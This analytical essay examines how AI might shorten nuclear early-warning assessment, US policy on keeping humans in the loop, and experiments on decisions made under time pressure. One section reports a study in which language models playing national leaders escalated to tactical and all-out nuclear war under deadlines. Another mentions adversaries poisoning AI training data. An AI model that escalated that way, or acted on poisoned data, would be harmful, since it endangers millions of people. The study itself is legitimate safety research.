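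The 90-second figure is a forecast by researchers outside the American system of how fast Americans might decide, not a new warning time. In Blair's timeline, the telephone calls alone take longer than 90 seconds, so a decision that fast would have to leave out most of the advisers and possibly the president. It also would not help an attacker whose missiles still took 20 minutes or more to reach a moving truck.

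Even if the forecast is wrong, it could give Chinese leaders who believe it a reason to keep more missiles armed and to shorten their own procedures. American officials could then point to China's faster posture as a reason to speed up theirs.

### Ways to give leaders more time

Governments can reduce the pressure to launch quickly without speeding up the assessment. The costs in this table are rough judgements, except where the text gives figures.

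| Remedy | Cost | What it would do | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan to ride out an attack but keep the option to launch on warning | Low | Lets a president wait without departing from the plan | In a crisis, officials may still press for an early launch |
| Give up launch on warning | Low | Prevents a launch from the silos on a false alarm | An attacker can be surer of destroying the silo missiles |
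| Protect a successor in a secret place | Low | Allows retaliation after the president's death | Confusion over who is in command, or a leak of the location |
| Build sturdier communications | Moderate to high | Gets orders to the submarines after an attack | One fault or explosion may disable many links |
| Put ICBMs on trucks or trains | High | Leaves fewer missiles in known places | Moving them in a crisis may look like preparation for an attack |

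Lowther and McGiffin did not want a stronger second strike to disrupt the modernisation plan, but the plan has been disrupted anyway. Kristensen and colleagues cite an estimate of $946 billion for 2025 to 2034, nearly twice the ten-year figure that Lowther and McGiffin used. In 2024 the Pentagon estimated that the new silo missile, Sentinel, would cost $141 billion, and the missile is several years late. The Air Force had expected to reuse the old silos and cables, but now has to build new silos and replace more than 7,500 miles of cable.

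Mobile missiles could go over budget too, so these overruns don't show that they would be cheaper. In 2023 a commission set up by Congress recommended that the United States consider them. But the submarines can already retaliate after a first strike, so the United States could rely on them without buying any new missile.

Lowther and McGiffin's other main objection, that a first strike might kill the leadership, is much stronger. Protecting successors and improving communications would address that danger directly and would probably cost far less than a new missile force. These measures would also leave the decision to a person who knows that nuclear weapons have exploded. A successor would still need reliable information about who had attacked and what was left.

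Lowther has since written more favourably about waiting before retaliating. In *The Evolving Context for Deterrence*, Cimbala and Lowther (2024) discuss hypersonic missiles that could hit Europe from nearby Russian bases. Leaders might have only a few minutes and might not know whether the warheads were nuclear. They conclude that the only workable answer may be a force that can survive the first strike, so that leaders can find out what hit them before they respond. They also warn that a British or French leader with a small arsenal might feel pressure to use it before losing it.

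Giving up launch on warning altogether is harder to judge than planning to ride out an attack. It would remove the chance of a mistaken launch from the silos, which a plan to wait only reduces, but an attacker would no longer have to worry about hitting empty silos. Losing that deterrent seems to matter fairly little for the United States, because an attacker would still have to use about 900 warheads and would still face the submarines. It would matter much more for a country with most of its weapons in silos and few submarines at sea.

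## What AI does in early-warning systems and how many minutes it could save

A president who wants to keep the option of launching on warning can use every spare minute. In an ICBM attack, AI that analysed the warning instantly could save about three minutes. It could save far more against an orbital weapon disguised as a satellite launch, but it would have to recognise the weapon at lift-off, which is much harder than analysing a missile's plume quickly.

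Warning systems have used automation from the start. Hays traces it to American missile-warning radars designed in the mid-1950s, which needed computers to filter cluttered echoes. By the 1970s, the Defense Support Program satellites automatically recognised the infrared signatures of missile plumes. The Space Force has now retired the last two of those satellites (Albon, 2026, *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*).

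### Tools in service, in development and on paper

Agahi and Hays describe most of the tools in this table. Only the oldest are clearly in service.

| Tool | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic filtering of radar echoes and recognition of plumes | Picks possible missiles out of the background | In service since the Cold War |
| Northrop Grumman's machine learning for the Space Force | Uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to remove false missile tracks | In development in 2024 |
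| Missile Defense Agency algorithms | Distinguish missile trajectories in cluttered surroundings | Experiments |
| Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine | Combines sensor data with intelligence reports and issues alerts | Call for proposals, closed September 2026 |
| Comparison with earlier launches | Checks whether a plume matches a known missile | Proposed |
| Detection of faulty sensors | Looks for unusual patterns in the readings | Proposed |
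| Networks that share tracking among radars and satellites | Follow gliders and other manoeuvring weapons from one sensor to the next | Proposed |

A false track is a path that a computer has pieced together from readings that do not come from a missile. When software removes false tracks, operators have fewer to rule out by hand.

Software that predicts a glider's path could show where to point the next satellite or radar. It could not reliably identify the glider's target, because the glider can still turn late in its flight.

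The newest plan comes from the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that buys technology from commercial companies. DIU's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* describes software that would combine radar data, satellite images, live video and classified intelligence reports. The software would attribute each event to a country or weapon and show the result within five seconds of receiving the data, preferably within two.

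Saving a few seconds makes almost no difference to a president, who hears nothing for at least four minutes in Blair's timeline. Seconds matter much more in missile defence, where operators have few interceptors and must quickly decide where to use them. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, presents the project in terms of missile defence.

DIU also wants every alert to come with a confidence score, the reasoning behind it and the source of the data. This would help an analyst justify a judgement to a commander. The same alerts could go to an analyst, a person supervising the system, or directly to an automated process.

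### What Strategic Command says AI may do

American policy keeps the decision to launch nuclear weapons with people. In a March 2025 statement to the Senate quoted by Hays, General Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, said the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". He also promised that a person would stay involved in every action "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" on nuclear use.

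The word "informing" extends this promise beyond the launch itself. A warning assessment informs the president, so the promise, read literally, also requires a person to help judge whether an attack is real. That would rule out assessment by software with no human review. But Cotton did not say how much the person has to do, so an officer with ten seconds to approve the software's assessment would technically be in the loop.

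Congress was less specific about warning. Its defence act for fiscal year 2025 included a policy statement that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. Its examples were how the weapons work, the validation of orders and the human actions needed to carry out a president's decision, all of which come after a warning is assessed.

Hays writes that the United States has made no explicit decision to put AI into the critical decision points of NC3. He puts automated threat assessment in his highest risk category, alongside an AI-directed strike, if it drives a launch-on-warning decision and people cannot see how the model works. He rates using AI to monitor equipment as low risk. Using it to sort information for command centres falls in between, because it could bias what leaders see. The software DIU wants would do this sorting, although DIU did not mention nuclear command in its call for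 proposals.

### At most three minutes in an ICBM attack

In Blair's timeline, warning teams receive satellite data at minute 1 and must report their confidence by minute 4. If software could produce a reliable assessment as soon as the data arrived, staff could start calling the president three minutes earlier.

The real saving would probably be smaller. A long-range missile's engines burn for about three minutes, and until they stop, nobody can calculate exactly how far it will fly. If the assessment depended on where the missile was going, it would have to wait until about minute 3, and AI would save one minute. Software could recognise a mass launch before then, but a human analyst could too.

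The next step, getting people on the phone, takes five minutes however quickly the analysis is done. In a crisis, the White House could save up to five minutes without AI by keeping the president's advisers on an open line. That is more time than perfect analysis would save.

With instant analysis, the STRATCOM commander would finish briefing the president at about minute 7 instead of minute 10. Radar confirmation would still come at minute 10, because the warhead has to rise above the radar's horizon, so under the two-sensor rule the president could not order a launch on warning any sooner. The president would have the three minutes before confirmation to consider the options or move to safety.

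The table adds three minutes to the earlier estimates of the decision window. The last column uses RAND's 1975 figure of seven minutes for silo missiles to get clear.

| Attack and flight time | Decision window now | Window with instant analysis | Radar confirmation | Last order that saves the silo missiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICBM, 30 minutes | 8 to 19 minutes | 11 to 22 minutes | Minute 10 | Minute 23 |
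| Glider, 25 minutes | 3 to 14 minutes | 6 to 17 minutes | Minute 22 | Minute 18 |
| Orbital weapon launched openly, 20 minutes | 0 to 9 minutes | 1 to 12 minutes | Minute 15 | Minute 13 |

Saving three minutes would matter most in the fastest attacks. On the less favourable assumptions, it would double a president's time to decide in a glider attack and provide one minute instead of none in an attack with an orbital weapon. But in both cases, radar would still confirm the attack too late for a launch order to the silos to be useful.

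Automation could also save time after the president decides, by sending the launch order faster. Lewis estimates that launching ICBMs takes two minutes, so a president could gain at most two minutes at this step. Horowitz and colleagues describe a US network that automated part of it. The network came into service in 1968 and, once a person had activated it, could keep transmitting a launch order after its command centres had been destroyed.

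AI might save more time in a false alarm than in a real attack. In November 1979, NORAD took eight minutes to identify a false alarm. A program that compared the display with the sensor data could have saved nearly all of that time, because the satellites had detected no launches, so there was no need to wait for radar to confirm an attack.

### Recognising a weapon disguised as a satellite

Wright and Fetter analyse a hypothetical Russian attack that copies a 2022 satellite launch. A Soyuz rocket carrying about a dozen weapons takes off from the Vostochny space centre. The first weapons fire the rockets that bring them down at minute 21, over northern Canada. They reach Omaha, near STRATCOM's headquarters, eight and a half minutes later, and the rest hit Washington at almost the same time.

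If analysts take the launch for a satellite, their first warning is the burn at minute 21. The time they would gain by recognising the weapon earlier is simply:

time gained = minute of the first burn − minute of recognition

Recognition at minute 1 would add 20 minutes of warning, and recognition at minute 4, when the teams normally report, would add 17. In a similar Chinese example, the weapons fly south and fire their rockets only at minute 65, so early recognition would add about an hour. An attacker could also launch two rockets hours apart and bring the weapons down together. Recognising the first rocket would then give nine to thirteen hours' notice.

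Faster analysis cannot match this. Once the braking rockets fire, there are less than nine minutes left, however good the software is.

The weapon would be very difficult to recognize, though, because the attacker would copy the launch site, rocket type and flight path that analysts use to identify a satellite launch. A model trained on those features would probably classify the weapon as a satellite with high confidence.

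Useful clues would therefore have to come from elsewhere, such as a missing notice to aircraft or an intelligence report of unusual activity at the launch site. Software like DIU's, which would read intelligence reports along with the sensor data, could be valuable here even if it took ten minutes.

The flight would not reveal the weapon until late. After the 2022 launch, the rocket's upper stage did not fire again until minute 34, so a burn at minute 21 would be 13 minutes early. The satellite imitated in the Chinese attack did not start changing its orbit for about 23 hours. Software with data on those earlier flights could flag the burn immediately, saving the time analysts might spend working out whether a satellite was just changing orbit.

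Harmless launches could also trigger false alarms. China and Russia made 110 space launches in 2025, so software that wrongly flagged one in a hundred would raise about one false alarm a year. That might be tolerable if the response was to move a presidential successor to a safe place, but it would be far too many if the response was to prepare a nuclear strike. The workload is also growing, as the United States, China and Russia together made more than twice as many launches in 2025 as in 2020.

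### Would leaders get to keep the extra minutes?

Supporters of automation argue that it can slow a crisis down. Horowitz and colleagues reason that if machines process information and send orders faster, leaders can spend more of the available time weighing ambiguous evidence. Hays similarly argues that if AI made the warning data clearer, leaders could hold longer conferences with more people.

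After the Cold War, the United States and Russia stopped aiming their missiles at each other in peacetime. Computers could reportedly restore either arsenal's wartime targets in 10 seconds, and Horowitz and colleagues think this made leaders more comfortable with the change. It is a partial precedent for using fast automation to help governments accept a safer routine. But Russian missiles would reportedly also return to their wartime targets if somebody launched them without a flight plan, even by accident.

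Opponents argue that military planners would use the extra time to launch sooner. Horowitz and colleagues acknowledge that a process with fewer steps may also have fewer safeguards. Hays warns that a faster process could bypass the sensors needed to confirm a first report and leave no time for real deliberation. He compares this with the 1988 incident in which the American cruiser *USS Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner.

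A more recent example comes from a conventional war, the 2026 war against Iran, in which American forces used AI to identify potential targets and greatly reduced targeting time. On 28 February, a strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people. Agahi cites the strike as an example of the danger of relying on AI assessments without properly checking the intelligence behind them, which would mean that too little of the time saved was spent on checking.

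According to Horowitz and colleagues, Chinese officials worry more about missing a real attack than about a false alarm, and China is investing in AI partly so that its forces can identify and respond to a disarming strike faster. A government with those priorities might also set its software to require less evidence before reporting an attack.

The two-sensor rule largely determines how the United States could use any minutes AI saves. While the rule applies, leaders can use the extra time only to think, call advisers or move people to safety. If the government dropped the rule to deal with gliders, planners could use those minutes to launch sooner. A government that wanted AI to give its leaders more time would therefore need to set the earliest moment for a launch order before it sped up the analysis.

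Some of the time AI saves could also be used for human interpretation. In 1983, Petrov's screen flashed the words "launch" and "missile strike", when the satellite had detected only a flash of light. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that warning systems should report what the sensor measured and leave the interpretation to the operator. This takes longer, but the operator is less likely to accept the machine's conclusion without thinking.

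### Objections that better software has weakened, and those it has not

AI has advanced greatly since Horowitz and colleagues wrote in 2019. Their discussion of automation was mostly about programs that follow "if-then" rules written by experts, which work well in predictable settings and badly in new ones. Poor performance in new settings is a much weaker objection to current models, which can handle text, images and situations that no programmer wrote a rule for. DIU's request for software that combines live video, radar data and written intelligence reports shows how much expectations have risen. Hays thinks the NC3 systems now being installed will probably still be in use when AI exceeds human abilities.

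Agahi argues that software may be good at detecting a launch and still not understand the political and military situation well enough to judge whether it is a threat. This objection is only partly out of date. A current model could read far more diplomatic reporting than an officer on a night shift. But as Horowitz and colleagues point out, signs of military preparation do not reveal what leaders intend, and the leaders may not have decided yet. A country preparing to retaliate can look just like one preparing to strike first, and more computing power would not show which it is doing.

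The Soviet program VRYAN shows how the available facts can also mislead. The KGB built it during the Cold War to compare Soviet and American strength and tell leaders when they would need to strike first to stop the United States from gaining a decisive advantage. Intelligence officers tended to send reports that fitted what the leadership already believed about American intentions. The program's calculations then reinforced those beliefs, and Soviet leaders, many of whom had trained as engineers, may have trusted the numbers more than other evidence. A better model would have found more patterns in the same slanted reports, unless it recognised that they were slanted.

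Deception remains a problem because attackers have better AI too, and every source of data that a warning system adds gives them another place to insert false information. Hays imagines a crisis in which an adversary has spent months trying to corrupt the data used to train American AI. Combining many sources makes a simple trick harder, since the attacker has to keep the false story consistent across all of them. It helps less when the deception is physical, as in Wright and Fetter's example, where the rocket really is a Soyuz and follows a satellite's path.

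The difficulty of testing may be the hardest objection to answer, because progress in AI cannot supply a record of real nuclear attacks to test systems on. DIU considers it an advantage if a company's software can use synthetic data and simulations, but these cannot replace such a record. Horowitz and colleagues add that good performance in peacetime could give leaders false confidence, because it would be poor evidence of how the system would behave in a crisis.

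Frequent updates make the problem worse. DIU prefers software that its operators can monitor and retrain automatically while it is in use. Retraining makes sense when threats change, but each retrained model is partly new, so the 30-year test of its false-alarm rate might have to start again.

The Pentagon's process for certifying nuclear systems was not made for this either. Hays describes certification as a formal process to ensure that a system will do exactly what its designers intended, even under attack. The Space-Based Infrared System has been certified. But the Pentagon is launching new tracking satellites faster than it is working out how to certify large networks of them, and Hays asks how much weight a president should give to their lower-quality data.

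One cautious approach would be to run new software alongside the existing warning teams for several years without letting it trigger anything. Officials could then compare its output with the analysts' judgments on thousands of ordinary launches and sensor faults. This would show how often the software raised false alarms and whether it saved the three minutes, but not whether it would recognise a real attack.

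## Experiments on decisions made against the clock

If people judge attacks badly when they have only a few minutes, that is a reason to let software judge them, provided it does better. Nobody can test this in a real attack, so researchers have put people into simulated crises, varied the choices they were given and, more recently, let AI models play the leaders. The results suggest that people overlook options they would have preferred. But few of these studies vary the time available, and none compares a person's judgement of a warning with a machine's.

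### The Nuclear Biscuit

The closest simulation of a president's position is The Nuclear Biscuit, named after the card that carries the president's launch codes. Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, and Moritz Kütt, of the Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy in Hamburg (IFSH), designed it for virtual-reality headsets.

The participant plays the president. An alarm sounds, an officer leads the participant to a secure facility, and a clock starts counting down from 15 minutes, as D’Agostino (2022) describes in *A VR journey into the nuclear bunker offers chilling lessons*. Strategic Command then asks for a decision. In the version that a reporter tried for The Guardian's *‘15 minutes to save the world’*, 299 missiles were approaching and the president had three options. According to IFSH's *15 Minutes to Save the World*, the options are retaliatory strikes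 that would kill between 5 and 45 million people.

Fifteen minutes is within the 8 to 19 estimated earlier for an ICBM attack, but the participant may have less than that to think. In *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, a podcast interview with Weiner, Riles gives the participant seven minutes to decide, perhaps because briefings take up the rest.

Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, a partner in the project, says Weiner and Kütt collected their data between September and December 2021. They recruited Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington, and ran one experiment and two "controlled observations".

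Riles reports that two-thirds of the participants launched nuclear weapons, often escalating the conflict, even when warned that the information was uncertain or the alarm might be false. Weiner's explanation is that people in a crisis fall back on learned language and habits, and protect military assets before human lives. In a November 2025 lecture, she argued that emotion and intuition dominate such decisions and that people may form their preferences on the spot (Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, 2025).

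The two-thirds figure is hard to assess because Riles does not give the number of participants or separate the students from the professionals. The margin of error would be about 9 percentage points either way with 100 participants, and about 17 with 30. *Nuclear Biscuit* (Weiner and Kütt, 2025) is a deposit of transcripts covering what participants did and the interviews afterwards, with public release delayed until 1 December 2025. It lists no related article.

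None of these accounts mentions a second group that had the same briefing and much more time, so even a precise figure would not show how the deadline affected people's decisions. Launching could have been rational for someone who believed the attack was real and wanted to save the silo missiles. It is more worrying that most people chose to launch even after being told that the alarm might be false.

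The options offered may explain part of this. If they were all strikes, the third who held back had to reject every one.

Unlike these participants, a president would have real lives at stake and would know his or her advisers, though most of those advisers would also be new to the procedure. The policy professionals are better stand-ins than the other participants, so separate results for them would be valuable. The study provides very little evidence about warning crews, who practise constantly and judge whether the data show an attack, whereas the participants chose how to respond to one.

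Any such simulation also has the problem that people who put on the headset know they are about to experience a nuclear crisis, so an attack seems likely from the start. Petrov, on an ordinary night shift in 1983, had good reason to think an attack was unlikely.

Global Zero, which campaigns against launch on warning, paid for much of the project. In its *At Munich Security Conference, World Leaders Experience Nuclear Crisis in VR*, Weiner said she hoped to raise awareness of the dangers of American policy and to study how people behave. These aims are a reason for researchers outside the project to analyse the transcripts, though they do not make the results wrong.

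### Putting "do not launch" on the list

Weiner separately tested the effect of the menu of options in a survey experiment. Some people could choose only among nuclear strikes with different death tolls, while others also saw an explicit option not to launch. More people declined to launch when they saw that option, according to Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible*. Many of them seem to be people who would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest deaths.

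Weiner concludes that these people wanted to hold back but lacked the presence of mind to reject all the options. Some of the effect may have a simpler explanation, which is that people filling in a survey may assume they must choose one of the listed answers, whereas a president can reject them all. The experiment would be more convincing if participants had known from the start that they could refuse every option and had still forgotten.

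In *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente likewise write that most people choose some form of retaliation when "no launch" is not among the options, even if they are deeply uneasy about it. They give no percentages and list what appears to be the full study, by Weiner and others, as a manuscript, so the size of the effect is less clear than its direction.

They propose that briefing materials list "do not launch" and "pause and verify" on the same page as the strike options and in the same format. This would not reduce the time the president has to decide. It could be worth doing even if the effect on a real president were small, because adding a line to a page takes almost no effort.

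### A smaller strike beside a larger one

A larger experiment shows that adding an option can also make people more willing to use nuclear weapons. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (Slovic, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) reports online surveys of 2,957 American adults in autumn 2024. Participants read about a ground war with Iran that the United States was expected to win. They could continue the war and lose a number of American soldiers that varied from survey to survey, or end it with a nuclear strike on a city.

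Half the participants first considered a strike that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, and the other half considered one that would kill 2 million. Later in the survey, everyone chose again with both strikes available.

| First strike offered | Support for it at first | Smaller strike, when both were available | Larger strike, when both were available | Total support for a strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
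| 100,000 deaths | 31.6% | 28.2% | 4.0% | 32.2% |
| 2 million deaths | 27.6% | 34.9% | 5.1% | 40.0% |

In the second group, 169 people who had preferred the ground war switched to the smaller strike once they could compare it with the larger one. That is roughly a fifth of those who had first rejected nuclear use. One participant called the smaller strike "kind of like a bargain".

The published results don't fit very well with press coverage, including Scientific American's, that called this a decoy effect. In a decoy effect, a clearly worse option makes another look good, as an overpriced medium popcorn helps to sell the large. A decoy should have worked on the first group, who had already considered the smaller strike and then saw a far worse one beside it. But that group's total support for bombing hardly changed, because 39 people switched from the ground war to the smaller strike and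 36 gave up on bombing altogether. Slovic and colleagues attribute the rise in the second group to people comparing a greater evil with a lesser one.

In the study's second group, 37.4 per cent of participants changed their minds. This is less alarming than it sounds, because more than half of those changes were from the larger strike to the smaller one, which would have killed far fewer people.

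The number of American soldiers at risk also had a strong effect. Support for the smaller strike was 13.8 per cent when the story did not mention troop losses, and 50 per cent when it said the ground war would kill 40,000 American troops. Support was also higher the more a participant favoured punitive policies at home, such as the death penalty. Accounting for these views removed most of the difference between Republicans and Democrats.

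The participants were deciding whether to use nuclear weapons first in a war their side was winning, and Slovic and colleagues report no time limit. The experiment therefore shows that the menu of options can change a choice even without time pressure. It did not test whether a deadline would make the effect stronger, although that is a reasonable guess, since comparing options is quicker than judging each one by itself.

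One advantage of the Iran scenario is that researchers have used versions of it repeatedly since 2017. Karlsson-Larsson, Slovic and colleagues (2025), in *To ‘use or not to use’ nuclear weapons?*, also asked people to explain their thinking. Their reasoning was related to the choice they had just made and to how strongly they felt that one bomb was better than the other. Because people gave their explanations after choosing, some may have been justifications. Most research in this area has had less follow-up. Kause, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *People’s Responses to Nuclear Weapons*, found 256 suitable articles published since the Cold War and only some evidence that the field was moving beyond scattered, one-off studies.

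### Would experts do better?

Daniel Post, one of the researchers on the Iran study, used to train the officers who advise on nuclear strikes at Strategic Command. He thinks presidents and generals are open to the same influences as everyone else. *The Risk of Relying on Cooler Heads to Prevail in Nuclear War*, by Post, Slovic and McDermott, reports that 89 per cent of a military sample expected to feel high levels of anger after a significant military escalation against them, and 29 per cent expected high levels of fear.

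That matters because earlier research links anger to lower estimates of risk and riskier choices, and fear to caution. If a president is more likely to be furious than frightened, it would be a mistake to count on fear for restraint. But these are predictions about feelings, which people often get wrong. The result also doesn't show what the officers would have recommended.

Training might help with the narrower task of checking a warning, which has procedures to follow and a right answer. The officers who dismissed the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 did this correctly, though slowly. Presidents have no comparable procedure for deciding on a nuclear strike that would kill millions of people, and they cannot get better at that decision through experience.

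### AI models facing a deadline

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement.

Twelve of the 21 games had an explicit deadline. Payne scored actions on a scale where 125 marks the start of nuclear threats and alerts, 450 the use of tactical nuclear weapons, 850 a threat of strategic nuclear strikes and 1,000 all-out nuclear war.

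| | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of a game | 21.6 turns | 11.1 turns |
| GPT-5.2: median of its highest action in each game | 175 | 900 |
| GPT-5.2: games won against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4: median of its highest action in each game | About 850 | About 850 |
| Claude Sonnet 4: games won against other models | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was so restrained that its opponents learned to ignore it. With a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game. It twice reached all-out war, both times because a random accident in the simulation raised its already extreme choice to the top of the escalation scale. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. None of the three models made a concession, even when losing.

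In one game, GPT-5.2 wrote that "time pressure" could bias its assessments towards the worst case. Six turns later, it nevertheless chose an expanded nuclear campaign, which an accident then turned into all-out war.

Unlike a president facing a missile warning, the language models in these games had as long as they needed to work out each move. Their deadline was a final turn, after which a losing position became permanent. The games therefore did not test how well a model judges a warning in a hurry, but they are relevant to the president's other problem, the pressure to launch the silo missiles before they are destroyed. A machine can think faster than the president and still have the same reason to act before it is too late.

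The evidence for this is limited. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, which may have caused some of the difference. There were also few games, only one of the three models changed its level of escalation so dramatically, and newer models may behave differently. Payne also mentions an earlier comparison by Lamparth and colleagues, in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China, and highly sensitive to how the scenario was framed. If that still holds, replacing the president's judgement with a model's would not eliminate framing effects.

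AI Frontiers objects that studies of this kind give AI a role it does not and will not have, because decisions about nuclear use will always be political. That is a good reason not to read the games as a forecast. They are still relevant to Lowther and McGiffin's fourth option, in which software would choose the response, but much less relevant to a program that looks for missile plumes.

### Would people question the software?

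Automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, is important here because most proposals keep a person in charge of the final decision. A short deadline could make the bias worse by leaving less time to check.

None of the experiments above compares how people respond to a warning with and without an AI system's assessment of it. Telling participants in The Nuclear Biscuit that the warning might be false made little difference to most of them, so a confidence score from an AI system might not make much difference either.

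In experiments on automated nuclear weapons, Schwartz and Horowitz asked British members of Parliament and two samples of the British public to imagine Russia invading Estonia and threatening countries that came to Estonia's aid. They found some evidence, which they call somewhat inconsistent, that people take a nuclear threat more seriously if a machine would carry it out. Members of the public thought automation made accidental nuclear use more likely, but the difference was not significant among members of Parliament. The results support the idea that a government might automate to frighten its opponents, but they do not show whether a warning officer would notice a machine's mistake.

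A useful test would give experienced crews a long series of simulated events, nearly all harmless, as they are in real life. Some crews would see only the sensor data, and others would also see a verdict from software that was occasionally wrong. Half of each group would have three minutes to decide, and half would have fifteen. Researchers could count how often crews accepted a false alarm or dismissed a real attack. The comparison would show whether software helped, whether extra time helped, and whether people with less time were worse at catching the software's mistakes.

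### Better menus, more time or faster assessment

The experiments so far, which include two kinds of study, give the most support to changing how advisers present the choices. The simplest change is to show waiting as an option, which would work within the existing timetable.

Other proposals from the same researchers are less suited to a missile attack. Slovic and colleagues want mandatory time for deliberation, structured dissent and an end to one person's sole authority. In NTI's *Risky Business*, Post suggests requiring a president to consult widely before using nuclear weapons when the situation is not urgent. That could prevent a rash first strike, but it doesn't cover missiles already in flight, when there may be ten minutes for everything. To deliberate that way, a president would have to wait until after the attack or do much of the deliberating before the crisis.

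The case for longer decision windows is plausible but indirect. Payne's games suggest that a final chance to act can encourage escalation, and a plan to ride out an attack would remove that chance. The obvious way to test this on people is to run The Nuclear Biscuit twice, once with the clock and once with a briefing that explains that the submarines can retaliate tomorrow. If nearly as many participants launched the second time, the deadline would matter less than critics of launch on warning believe.

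None of these studies directly supports machine assessment. It would have helped the participants in The Nuclear Biscuit only if it had exposed a false alarm before they had to choose. If the software had reported with high confidence that the attack was real, whether or not it was, they would have had the same three strikes to choose from and less reason to hesitate.
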